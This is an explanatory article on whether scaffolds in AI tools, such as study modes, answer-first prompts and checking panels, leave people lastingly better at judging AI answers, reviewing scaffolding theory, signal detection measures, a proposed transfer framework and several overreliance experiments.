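# Do interface scaffolds build lasting skill in evaluating AI outputs?

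## What is an interface scaffold, and what does checking an AI answer involve?

An interface scaffold is support that designers build into an AI tool to help people judge its output. It can be an explanation in numbered steps, a box that asks for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, or a panel of things to check. People need this support because chatbots and decision aids present wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and people often accept both. Researchers call accepting wrong AI output "overreliance". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) point out in *To Trust or to Think* that people overrely on AI even when they would have chosen better on their own.

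In the strict sense, a scaffold is temporary support that lets someone do a task they could not yet do alone, and its provider intends to withdraw it as they improve. An interface scaffold may help people check AI answers better while they have it, but leave them no better at checking once it is removed. The Epistemic Transfer Effect measures the lasting effect as the difference in later unaided accuracy on new claims between people who practised with an AI tool and a specified comparison group.

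### Where the idea comes from

The term "scaffold" comes from developmental psychology. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, studied how a tutor taught children aged three to five to build a wooden pyramid that they could not at first build alone. The tutor handled the parts of the task that the child could not manage, leaving the child free to work on the rest. The main aim, as Stone (1998) explains in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, was for the child to understand what the task required, so that she would need less help the next time. Stone lists the six kinds of help identified in the 1976 paper: winning the child's interest, reducing the number of possible moves, keeping the goal in view, pointing out the features that matter, containing frustration, and demonstrating a solution.

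The 1976 account also requires the learner to be able to recognise a solution before she can produce one. Checking a chatbot's answer consists entirely of recognition, so someone who cannot yet tell a good answer from a bad one lacks the ability that the original tutors assumed.

The toy had 21 blocks, which children pegged together into layers and stacked from largest to smallest. In *The Why?*, Wood (2021) later described five levels of help. At the first, the tutor makes a general remark, such as telling the child to have a go. At the second, she makes a specific suggestion, such as looking for the next biggest blocks, and at the third she also points. At the fourth, she narrows the next move to two options, and at the fifth she makes the move herself. When the child fails, the tutor immediately gives more help. When the child succeeds with help, she gives less the next time until she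 says nothing, a gradual, planned withdrawal called fading.

Wood insists that this is harder than it sounds. The tutor has to remember how much help she gave last time and whether it worked, and she has to resist doing the step herself. He concedes that tutoring of this quality is rare in everyday life, and treats it as an ideal that matters most for struggling learners.

Some early evidence suggests that the adjusting matters. Stone describes a 1978 experiment in which Wood and two colleagues taught a similar puzzle to 32 three-year-olds, eight to a group. One group got help that became more or less explicit depending on how the child had just done. Another got only demonstrations, and a third got help that switched between the most and least explicit levels regardless of how the child did. The children who got adjusted help did best when they later worked alone, but the groups were small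 and nobody had measured the children's ability beforehand. In 1991, Pacifici and Bearison tested 29 three-year-olds before and after the help, using different puzzles from the one they practiced on. Both groups improved, but children helped step by step by an experimenter improved more than those helped by their mothers. This doesn't settle the question either, because a trained experimenter differs from a mother in more than the timing of help. Both studies did test children working alone after the help had stopped, and an AI scaffold that is said to teach should be tested the same way.

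In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) traces the word "fading" to a 1989 text by Collins, Brown and Newman, though the practice is older. He argues that fading is part of the definition of scaffolding. He calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence", because the person and the tool accomplish together what the person does not do alone. Pea notes that people could not do many kinds of computer-based work without the computer, so fading is out of the question there. A checking panel that is always present could be good support of this permanent kind. One would then want to know its Tool-Removal Cost, which is how far current accuracy drops without the panel after practice.

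Pea also worried about educational software that makes students fill in templates shaped like scientific reasoning. He suggested that students might be parroting the form, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic while following cues from its owner. His test was whether students would still use the distinctions, such as between observation and interpretation, once the software was gone.

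### What AI scaffolds do

Designers use the word for features that work in quite different ways. It helps to sort them by what they do to the user.

Some scaffolds display the steps behind an answer, its sources, the AI's stated confidence, or a for-and-against explanation, which argues both that the answer is right and that it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues built two simple examples for a nutrition task. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In one version, a simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and its top four substitutions, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. The other version also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure. Neither version required participants to read this information.

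Other scaffolds require users to act or wait. Buçinca and colleagues call these cognitive forcing functions, steps that make users think before accepting a suggestion. In the same nutrition task, one version made participants choose first and then revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. Another hid the suggestion until they clicked for it, and a third made them wait 30 seconds. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca and colleagues explain that medical researchers distinguish these devices from educational strategies, which aim to improve a clinician's future decisions. Forcing functions are meant to improve the decision at hand. They may reduce errors while in use, but they weren't designed to build lasting skill, so calling them scaffolds implies a benefit that the original devices weren't meant to provide.

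Other scaffolds prompt planning and reflection. For *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) built an AI writing tool that answered a first request with panels instead of a draft. The AI generated the panels to fit the request, and the writer used them to specify her goals and break the task into parts before the tool produced a draft. For a second piece of writing, the researchers removed the panels all at once. That is a fair way to find out what remains, but it isn't the step-by-step withdrawal that Wood describes. The panels also dealt with what the writer wanted and left her to judge whether the draft was true.

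### Study and learning modes

The best-known commercial examples are the study modes of the large chatbots. OpenAI launched one in ChatGPT in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it combines Socratic questions, hints, quizzes and prompts for self-reflection to help students learn something rather than just finish something. The company also advertises "scaffolded responses", meaning information in easy-to-follow sections. This is very different from the pyramid example, because clear sections are good layout, which a reader may need as much after months of use as on the first day.

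Study mode is still available on all plans and with all ChatGPT models, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. The user can switch it on or off, a parent can schedule it for a teenager's account, and some schools can require it. OpenAI says the mode adapts to the student's level, so it provides part of the adjustment Wood describes, but the help page describes no plan for withdrawing the support as the student improves.

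Google and Anthropic announced similar features. Google's *Guided Learning in Gemini* presents a "learning companion" that asks probing questions, breaks problems into steps and aims for deep understanding. Anthropic released its version, learning mode, to universities first. *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) said the mode would guide students' reasoning and help them develop critical thinking. The company's *Navigating AI in education together* goes further, naming "capable, independent thinkers" as the goal. Anthropic opened the mode to everyone as a selectable style a few months after the launch, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*.

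These aims concern learning a subject, or thinking in general. Checking the AI's answers is a different skill. A student could learn a lot about enzymes from a Socratic chatbot without ever catching it in a mistake. OpenAI does warn that study mode can make mistakes and that users should double-check important information.

Letting learners decide when to use support also has a drawback. When Wood and his collaborator Heather Wood built a computer tutor, they could not decide in advance how long it should wait before stepping in, so they let children ask for help. But Wood reports from the wider research that children who know less tend to be less likely to seek help when they are in trouble and less able to use it when they get it. Pea saw the same problem in software that let students choose their own support, and remarked that such students need scaffolds for the scaffolds. If adults are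 similar, the people who most need a study mode or a checking panel may be the least likely to turn it on.

### Checking one answer

Suppose someone in Britain wants to run a 2,000-watt heater and a 1,500-watt kettle from a single 13-amp extension lead, and asks a chatbot whether she can. An invented answer might run:

> Yes. British mains voltage is nominally 230 volts. A 13-amp extension lead can carry about 3,900 watts. Your heater and kettle together draw 3,500 watts, so one lead can safely run both.

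To check the answer, she has to separate its four claims: the voltage, the capacity of the lead, the combined load, and the conclusion that the arrangement is safe. The voltage is right, and so is the combined load, which she can add up in her head.

Then she has to find the claim that the conclusion depends on and that she doesn't yet have grounds to believe, which here is the capacity of the lead. If 3,900 watts is wrong, the "yes" may be wrong too, even if the rest of the answer is sound. Looking up the mains voltage would only confirm a true statement, and it might even make her more confident in the whole answer.

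Next she needs a test that does not depend on the chatbot. Power in watts is volts multiplied by amps, and 230 × 13 is 2,990. The figure of 3,900 would need a supply of 300 volts. The lead would therefore be overloaded by about 500 watts. She could also read the rating on the lead itself. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure would be a poor test, because the system that produced the error may well repeat it.

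Finally, she decides how confident to be. After the multiplication, she can be nearly certain that the answer is wrong. If the multiplication had confirmed the capacity, she still shouldn't have been certain that the answer was right, because a lead can safely carry less while it is wound on its reel, and the answer didn't mention that.

A scaffold can help with only some of this work. A display of steps would have separated the claims for her, but it would also have put "3,900 watts" on its own line, where a hurried reader could mistake it for a verified figure. Asking her to answer first would have helped if she knew the formula. Otherwise, she would have had only a guess to compare with the AI's answer. A prompt such as "what would have to be true for this to be safe?" points towards the capacity of the lead but gives no further help. Checking this answer depends largely on knowing some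 school physics, which a general habit of caution does not supply.

### Better judgement or just more suspicion

The goal of scaffolds and checking is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct AI output and rejecting incorrect output. Both matter, because a user who rejects everything avoids overreliance but gets no use from the AI.

A user reviews 100 AI answers, half of which are right. She accepts 40 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, so her accuracy is 60%: she has correctly accepted 40 answers and correctly rejected 20. With a scaffold, she accepts 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. She accepts ten fewer wrong answers, which would look like success in a study that measured only overreliance. But she also rejects ten more right answers, so her accuracy is still 60%. If she had accepted 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, her accuracy would have risen to 70%.

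Two different things can change here. One is her acceptance threshold, meaning how readily she accepts answers in general, whether or not they are right. The other is discrimination, her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, separates them with a simple picture. Every answer leaves the user with some impression of soundness. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap. She accepts whatever lies above her threshold. Moving the threshold changes how many answers of both sorts she accepts, while the distance between the centres of the curves stays where it was. That distance is the measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"):

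d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 80% becomes 0.84, and 40% becomes −0.25. In the first case, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
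|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scaffold | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 0.59 |
| With the scaffold | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 0.51 |
| With better discrimination | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 1.09 |

The scaffold made her warier and no more discerning. Only in the last row does she tell the answers apart better.

Accuracy alone can hide this, because it depends on how many of the AI's answers are right. If her shares stay the same and 90 of the 100 answers are right, her accuracy would be 76% before the scaffold and 60% with it, while a user who accepted everything without reading would score 90%. If only 10 are right, her accuracy would rise from 44% to 60% with the scaffold, although her discrimination has not improved. Tests made up mostly of wrong answers therefore tend to reward suspicion, and the same suspicion would greatly reduce participants' accuracy with an AI that is usually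 right.

Small samples can also mislead. When one person judges 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the standard error of their d′ is roughly 0.25, so the drop from 0.59 to 0.51 is too small to distinguish from chance. Even the rise to 1.09 could be luck in a single user. Showing that a scaffold has improved anyone's judgement requires many people, or a great many answers judged by each person.

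## How can one tell whether a skill has outlasted its scaffold?

A user may catch more of a chatbot's errors when a panel points her to the weak claims, but her score doesn't show whether she has learned to find them herself or is only following the panel. To find out, researchers have to test her again later without the panel. The result will depend on what they remove, whether they tell her to check, how long they wait, which claims they use and whom they compare her with.

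### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what people do during practice or right after it, from learning, which is the relatively permanent change that lets people retain a skill and use it elsewhere. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of experiments in which the two diverge.

A 1968 experiment tested something close to a scaffold. People practised following a moving target with a joystick, while another person physically guided the movements of some of them. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

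Memory experiments show the same reversal. In one, people read a passage and then either read it again or tried to recall it, without feedback. Those who had read it twice remembered more after five minutes, but those who had tried to recall it remembered more after two days and after a week.

Poor performance during practice is also an unreliable guide to lasting skill. People who practised calculating the volumes of four shapes in mixed order solved fewer problems during practice than people who practised one shape at a time, but solved more a week later. Users could therefore learn more from a scaffold that slows them down and lets them make mistakes than from one that keeps their scores high.

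Researchers also can't rely on asking people whether they have learned. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students thought studying in one block was more effective than spacing it out, although hundreds of experiments suggest the opposite. Users who report that a scaffold made them more critical may be making a similar mistake. These experiments show that practice scores are often misleading, but none of them involved catching an AI's errors, so they can't show which scaffolds will mislead.

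Research on AI in education already faces this problem. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure "student learning" but reported a gain in "academic performance". They think the large gain, about 0.7 standard deviations, probably reflects success at the immediate task, though they did not reanalyse the data. Performance and learning can differ widely. In a high-school mathematics trial summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse on a later exam without it.

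### What the researchers take away

In *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, Salomon separates effects *with* a computer, which people get while using it, from effects *of* the computer, which remain afterwards. To find the lasting effects of an interface scaffold, researchers have to remove either the scaffold alone or the AI altogether.

These tests measure different skills. If the woman with the heater, the kettle and the extension lead loses her checking panel but keeps the chatbot, she will read that the lead can carry 3,900 watts and has to notice that the figure needs checking. If she loses the chatbot too, she has to work out the safe load herself. She might be able to do the multiplication but not think to do it when a fluent answer seems to have done it for her. She might also sense that 3,900 looks wrong without knowing how to get the right figure.

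The more direct test of whether people have become better at evaluating AI outputs is to remove only the scaffold and leave the AI in place, as Kewenig and colleagues did with their writing panels. Removing the AI as well tests how well people judge things without an AI to consult, which is a different but also important question.

Even "without AI" needs a definition, because people working without AI use quite different abilities depending on whether they have a search engine, a set of source cards or only their memory.

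### Ability and habit

People taking a test of how well they check AI outputs know that they are supposed to check, but outside the test nobody tells them to. Perkins and Tishman (2001), in *Dispositional Aspects of Intelligence*, distinguish abilities from dispositions, meaning how people tend to use their abilities when nothing prompts them. They divide dispositions into sensitivity, noticing that a situation calls for some kind of thinking, and inclination, being willing to make the effort.

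Their evidence comes from reasoning about public controversies. They describe a study of 320 people, from high-school freshmen to adults who had left school years before. On average, these people offered about a third as many considerations for the other side as for their own. In follow-up studies with secondary-school students, the experimenter then pressed for more, and the number of arguments for the other side rose by 700% on average. A large percentage increase is easier to reach from a small base, and the number of arguments is a poor measure of their quality. Still, the students could clearly produce many more arguments for the other side than they did without prompting.

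Perkins and Tishman also designed a three-step test to separate sensitivity, inclination, and ability. In one story, Mrs. Perez decides to relocate with her employer, although she doesn't particularly want to, because she can't think of another option. Readers first underline anything that strikes them as poor thinking, which tests sensitivity. They then learn that Mrs. Perez's friends disagree about whether she considered enough options, and describe how they would think in her place, which tests inclination. Finally, they list other options for her, which tests ability.

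Researchers could test whether people check AI answers in a similar way. They could ask people to write a report with a chatbot that occasionally makes mistakes, and record who looks anything up. They would wait until afterwards to point to one answer and ask whether it is right. A study that only asks people to mark answers true or false measures their ability to check, but not whether they would check unprompted. This matters for scaffolds because when a panel appears with every answer, the user doesn't have to notice when a check is needed. She may become quite good at the checks the panel prompts and never start one herself.

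### How long afterwards, and on what

The researchers in the joystick and reading experiments would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had tested people only after a few minutes. Even with two tests, it can be hard to tell how an effect changes over time, as an experiment with ChatGPT shows. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the sessions allowed AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students in those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and a week later they scored 3.9 points higher.

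The estimated benefit fell by nearly half in a week, but the data can't establish that the benefit faded. The difference between the two estimates is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.32), and the week-later gain is itself uncertain (p = 0.068). The first test alone would have given a clear result about the first hour but no information about the following week. The tests measured knowledge of the topic rather than skill in checking what an AI says about it.

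The choice of test items matters as much as the delay. Using a skill on new items is called transfer, and it is near or far depending on how much the new task resembles the old one. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes three distances for claims that people have to verify. Suppose someone has practised on the extension lead:

- A near claim resembles the practice claims in subject and in the kind of evidence needed. She might check whether a 10-amp lead can power a toaster and an iron.
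- An intermediate claim keeps the subject and changes the evidence. She might check whether a lead is suitable for outdoor use, which means reading its markings instead of multiplying.
- A far claim needs the same strategy in another subject. She might check a dose of children's medicine by multiplying the child's weight by the amount per kilogram.

A scaffold could produce excellent near transfer by teaching people one formula. Showing that it taught them to evaluate AI answers in general requires evidence of far transfer on several different claims, because people who succeed on a single medical question may simply have known about medicine.

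### Two measures and four groups

Trattner's paper aims to give studies of AI-assisted fact-checking a common design based on two measures. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) measures what earlier practice changed, and the Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) measures what the tool is contributing now.

Slightly simplified, his formula for the first is:

ETE(c, k; τ, d, b, q) = E[ Y(c, q; τ, b) − Y(k, q; τ, b) ]

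Y is 1 if a person judges a claim correctly in the later test and 0 otherwise. E is the average over people and new claims. c stands for practice with the AI tool, and k for whatever the comparison group did instead. The other letters stand for conditions that must be the same for both groups: the delay (τ), the transfer distance of the claims (d), the resources other than AI that people may use (b), and the rules for any tests and feedback in between (q). If people who practised with the tool later judge 68% of new claims correctly and the comparison group judges 63% correctly, the ETE is 5 percentage points.

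Nobody can start fresh with both kinds of practice, so researchers cannot observe both values of Y for the same person. Instead, they assign people at random and compare group averages. A tool's ETE is therefore always relative to a particular alternative, and the figure can't be interpreted without knowing which one.

The second formula compares people who have the tool at the moment with people who don't:

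TRC(c; π, b) = E[ Y(c, H, 1; b) − Y(c, H, 0; b) ]

Here 1 means that the tool is available and 0 that it isn't, H is everything the person has been through in the study so far, and π is the rule by which the researchers decide who gets the tool on which claim. Researchers should also specify this comparison, because the people without the tool must have had the same practice as the people with it. They should assign the tool at random. If everybody judges the first claims with the tool and the last ones without it, the effect of removing it can't be separated from the effects of tiredness or growing experience. Trattner acknowledges this flaw in his study of 552 American adults.

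The name "Tool-Removal Cost" can be misleading, because a TRC doesn't show that someone depends on the tool or has lost an earlier skill. A TRC of 20 points could describe a good judge who scores 90% with an excellent tool and 70% without it, or someone who scores 70% with the tool and 50% without it, which is no better than guessing. A TRC can also be negative, if the tool makes judgements worse.

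Trattner wants researchers to assign people to four kinds of practice:

- With answer-first AI, the system gives its verdict and explanation before the user has recorded a judgement.
- With evidence-first AI, the system presents evidence and requires a judgement before it reveals the same verdict and explanation. This is a cognitive forcing function.
- In active practice, people verify similar claims without AI, using the same sources.
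- With no additional practice, people spend the same time on something unrelated.

Everyone takes a baseline test first. After practice, the AI groups judge some new claims with the tool and some without, which gives the TRC. After an interval of, for example, 7 to 14 days, everyone judges more new claims without AI, which gives the ETE. The TRC test adds a little extra practice, so he suggests giving it to only some people in each group, chosen at random, and measuring the ETE among the rest.

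A demanding test compares people who spend an hour checking claims with an AI to people who spend an hour checking them unaided. Both groups spend the hour thinking about claims, and many people would improve somewhat with any tool. Only this comparison shows whether the AI added anything lasting or took up time that people could have used better.

### How one tool can be a loan and a gain

In Trattner's hypothetical example, later accuracy without AI on new claims is 70% after either practice with the AI or active practice, and 60% after no additional practice. The TRC is 20 points.

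| Comparison group | Later accuracy after AI practice | Later accuracy in comparison group | ETE | Reading, given a TRC of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active practice | 70% | 70% | 0 points | Verification on loan |
| No additional practice | 70% | 60% | +10 points | Gain in capability |

Compared with active practice, the tool adds 20 points while people have it and nothing afterwards, which Trattner calls "verification on loan". Compared with no additional practice, the same people's scores show a lasting advantage of 10 points. A company that ran only the second comparison could truthfully advertise lasting improvement, and a critic who ran only the first could be just as truthful in answering that the tool teaches nothing extra.

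Which comparison is more useful depends on what people would otherwise be doing. For trainee journalists who would spend the hour checking claims by hand, the fair comparison is active practice, and the tool gives them no lasting advantage. For someone who would have spent the hour watching television, the fair comparison is no additional practice, and 10 points is a real benefit. Calling a skill "on loan" therefore doesn't mean that people learned nothing from practising with the AI. If accuracy after AI practice had been 65% in the example, people would have done worse than after active practice but better than after no practice.

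Neither comparison shows whether anyone improved. If all three groups had started at 75% on equally difficult claims, the AI group would have dropped five points, and the people who did nothing would have dropped further.

### Faults to look for

Six faults can make a study of lasting skill look more conclusive than it is. Trattner lists most of them as things to avoid.

- There is no control group. If people judge better in the fourth week of using a tool than in the first, they may have learned from the tool, or from four weeks of judging claims.
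- The test repeats items from practice. People may then simply remember that a claim was false, and close paraphrases cause the same trouble.
- The researchers haven't matched the item sets for difficulty. If the claims in the final test are hard enough to lower anyone's score by ten points, people whose skill has not changed will seem to have lost some. Researchers can avoid this by rotating the sets, so that one person's baseline claims are another's final test.
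- The assistant is always right. Users then do best by accepting everything, and the study can't show whether they would catch an error. Without any wrong answers to accept or reject, nobody can even calculate d′.
- Too many people drop out. Suppose that half of a group of 100 judge 80% of claims correctly and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. If a tiresome interface drives away 30 of the weaker half, the average among those who return is 74%, although nobody has improved. Equal dropout rates across groups don't rule this out, since different sorts of people may be leaving.
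- The researchers read a non-significant result as "no effect". An estimated difference of zero with a confidence interval from −8 to +8 points is compatible with a substantial benefit and with substantial harm.

The last fault affects the 70/70/60 example because an ETE of zero defines a loan. Trattner wants researchers to state in advance the largest difference they will ignore, and to call two groups equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside that margin. With a margin of five points, an interval from −3 to +3 would qualify, but an interval from −8 to +8 would leave the question unresolved, and he wants researchers to report it as unresolved.

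### Where the framework stops

The framework is a proposal in a working paper, and Trattner says the paper doesn't validate labels such as "verification on loan" or the thresholds for applying them. Nobody has yet shown that a tool with that profile in one study will have it in another, or that the profile helps anyone design a better tool. The underlying comparisons are better established, since they are randomised contrasts that researchers use in many fields.

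Trattner's main formulas use accuracy, so a tool that only made people more suspicious could still show a positive ETE if most of the test claims were false. A balanced set of claims reduces this risk, and Trattner suggests also reporting how much more credible people find true claims than false ones. An ETE also can't identify what caused a difference in later accuracy. Evidence-first AI differs from answer-first AI in the order of events, the effort it demands and perhaps how far people feel the judgement is their own, and any of these could be the cause.

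The ETE as he defines it also removes the AI, so it doesn't quite measure skill in evaluating AI outputs. Researchers could adapt it by using AI-written answers, some right and some wrong, as the new claims in the final test, with no scaffold.

Some skills aren't worth retaining. A calculator is useful to people who never learn arithmetic from it, as Trattner points out, and a specialised professional tool can be valuable even if its users could never do as well without it. He thinks transfer matters most when people use a tool repeatedly, the task involves strategies they can learn, errors have real consequences, and they are likely to face similar decisions without comparable help.

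## Do prompts that make people stop and think improve checking while in use?

Designers expect cognitive forcing functions, such as having to answer first or wait, to help people while they are in use, so the natural test is how well people judge the AI's answers during that time. The best-known experiment found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but it is much less clear that they became better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones.

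### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions with the meal-photograph task described earlier. Participants used one menu to choose an ingredient to remove and another to choose its replacement, each with about ten options. In the simple versions, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared beside the photograph immediately.

The three forcing functions (answering first, clicking to see the suggestion, and waiting 30 seconds) changed only the timing of this information. Only answering first required a judgement. People with the button could click it immediately every time, or never. People who had to wait saw the message "AI is processing the image", although the AI was simulated and had nothing to process. The researchers hoped these people would form their own guess while they waited.

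The researchers recruited 260 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 199, mostly dropping people who repeatedly removed ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant answered 26 questions in two blocks, with a different version of the interface in each. Two were practice questions, and the AI was wrong on six of the other 24. Each time, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate one instead. Participants could catch the mistake by spotting the missed ingredient in the photograph.

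The clearest results concern the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made some other mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions, which make people stop and think, reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct choices. But people without AI did much better on the same questions. Their share of correct choices was 41 percentage points higher than that of people who saw the wrong suggestions with simple explanations, and forcing functions closed 19 points of that gap.

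Across all the questions, forcing functions made no significant difference. Participants given forcing functions and those given simple explanations both did better than people without AI, but worse than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. The fall in overreliance was not significant on a stricter measure that required participants to get both ingredients right. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, 9% managed this with forcing functions and 3% with simple explanations, compared with 18% with no AI.

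The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so a designer can't use this experiment to choose among a button, a delay and a request to answer first.

### Did people become more discerning?

Buçinca and colleagues did not separately measure how well people told right AI answers from wrong ones, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. People did 19 points better on those questions with forcing functions than with simple explanations, but only one point better overall, so they must have done slightly worse on the others. By this estimate, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with simple explanations and 67% with forcing functions.

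If we treat these figures as the shares of correct suggestions that people accepted, d′ rises from about 0.2 to about 0.5. People would then have become somewhat more discerning as well as more suspicious, which is better than a shift in the acceptance threshold alone. But a d′ of 0.5 is still poor; the user in the earlier example scored 0.59 without a scaffold.

This estimate is weak evidence. It comes from rounded averages, and the drop from 72% to 67% could easily be due to chance. Participants were also choosing among ten ingredients, so some who agreed with the AI may have reached the same answer without it.

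### People who enjoy effortful thinking

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split their participants into a higher and a lower half. They worried that an interface that demands more thought would mostly help people who already like to think, and they concluded that it did.

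Some of their figures support this. When the AI was wrong, the higher group's rate of getting both ingredients right rose from 2% to 11%, while the lower group's change from 3% to 6% was not significant. Overreliance in choosing what to remove fell from 77% to 57% in the higher group and from 50% to 37% in the lower group, though the lower group's drop was again not significant.

But the groups improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the higher group and from 9% to 26% in the lower. The researchers analysed the groups separately, and a statistically significant result in only one group does not show that the gains differed. The same rough arithmetic as before gives a rise in d′ of about 0.4 for the higher group and 0.15 for the lower. That fits their conclusion, but each estimate is based on half the participants.

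The baseline results are also odd, because with simple explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's mistakes more often than the others did. The main reason seems to be that people who enjoy thinking less made more mistakes of their own (38% against 16%). Someone who picks a wrong ingredient that the AI didn't suggest counts as having avoided overreliance, even though she hasn't successfully checked anything.

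### Prompts about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan for the task, followed by a draft, and the user has to decide whether the whole approach makes sense. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans with 214 people in Britain and the United States.

Each participant reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. The researchers had prepared the material with the language model GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, so they had the same faults. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through their assigned forcing function, rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers then coded whether the feedback identified the fault or correctly found none.

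They compared four versions of the interface:

- In the assumptions version, participants selected a step of the plan and worked out what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. They could pick from a list or write their own answer.
- In the what-if version, they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group did both exercises in that order.
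- The control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".

The assumptions group had the lowest rate of overreliance (accepting bad drafts), significantly lower than the what-if group's, which was the highest. It also had the lowest rate of underreliance (rejecting sound drafts). Both results would be expected if the exercise helped people tell good drafts from bad ones. But neither rate differed significantly from the control group's, so the simple comparisons don't show that any of the exercises worked better than the control group's button.

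Those comparisons also treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Ghosh and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that allowed for differences among people and tasks. As they describe it, the result was reversed, with the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group less than half those in the control group (odds ratio 0.45).

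The second analysis may have predicted *inaccurate* feedback and been mislabelled as predicting accurate feedback. That would explain why it ranks all four groups in exactly the reverse order from the raw results, and why it shows people giving more accurate feedback on faulty plans than on sound ones, when the raw results show the opposite. If the label is wrong, the assumptions exercise did beat the button by a good margin. But Ghosh and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and as printed their two analyses conflict. The experiment is a promising hint, but not firm evidence, that one kind of prompt improves discrimination.

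It gives better evidence that the kind of prompt matters. To work out an assumption, readers look at something already in the plan. To imagine a failure, they have to trace consequences through steps that haven't happened, which takes more work and may not lead them to the actual fault. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin. The assumptions exercise took them back to a particular step, which seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source material. Going back to a step in this way is much closer to checking an answer than waiting 30 seconds is.

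Several interviewees also went back to the source documents during the exercises, including some who had barely looked at them before. So a prompt can help by getting people to consult evidence outside the AI's answer, even if its question is not especially clever.

Changing one's mind is a poor measure of success. In the simple comparisons, people revised their readiness ratings more often after the assumptions exercise than after clicking the button, but this difference disappeared in the second analysis. A revised rating may also be worse than the original, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that people who changed their ratings more did not always become more accurate.

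### Does it help to answer first?

Asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's is probably the most intuitive forcing function. It gets them to think about the question first and gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. But they may still abandon their own answer once they see the AI's.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. For each question, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then saw it again with one of six kinds of support. On the questions where the AI was wrong, participants initially gave 203 right answers. They gave up 94 of these, nearly half, after seeing the AI's suggestion. They corrected only 19 wrong answers on those questions.

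On questions where the AI was right, participants corrected 200 wrong answers and abandoned 62 right ones. The AI's advice helped overall, mostly because it was right on more than three-quarters of the questions. A great deal of overreliance can remain even when people answer first. But no group saw the AI's suggestion first, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answering first reduced overreliance.

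Two of the six supports required people to do something extra. In one, the AI asked questions to make them reflect on its suggestion, and in the other, they entered how confident they were. Neither produced a significant gain in accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that these supports may have reduced performance, but with 18 people in each group, the results are too imprecise to establish harm or rule out a useful benefit. The reported tests also cover accuracy rather than how well people told correct AI suggestions from incorrect ones, so they can't show whether the questions made people more discerning or only more hesitant.

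An interface can also apply the idea to a whole task by withholding the AI until the user has done some work. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested this with 393 Americans. Participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in return for dropping lawsuits. They had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

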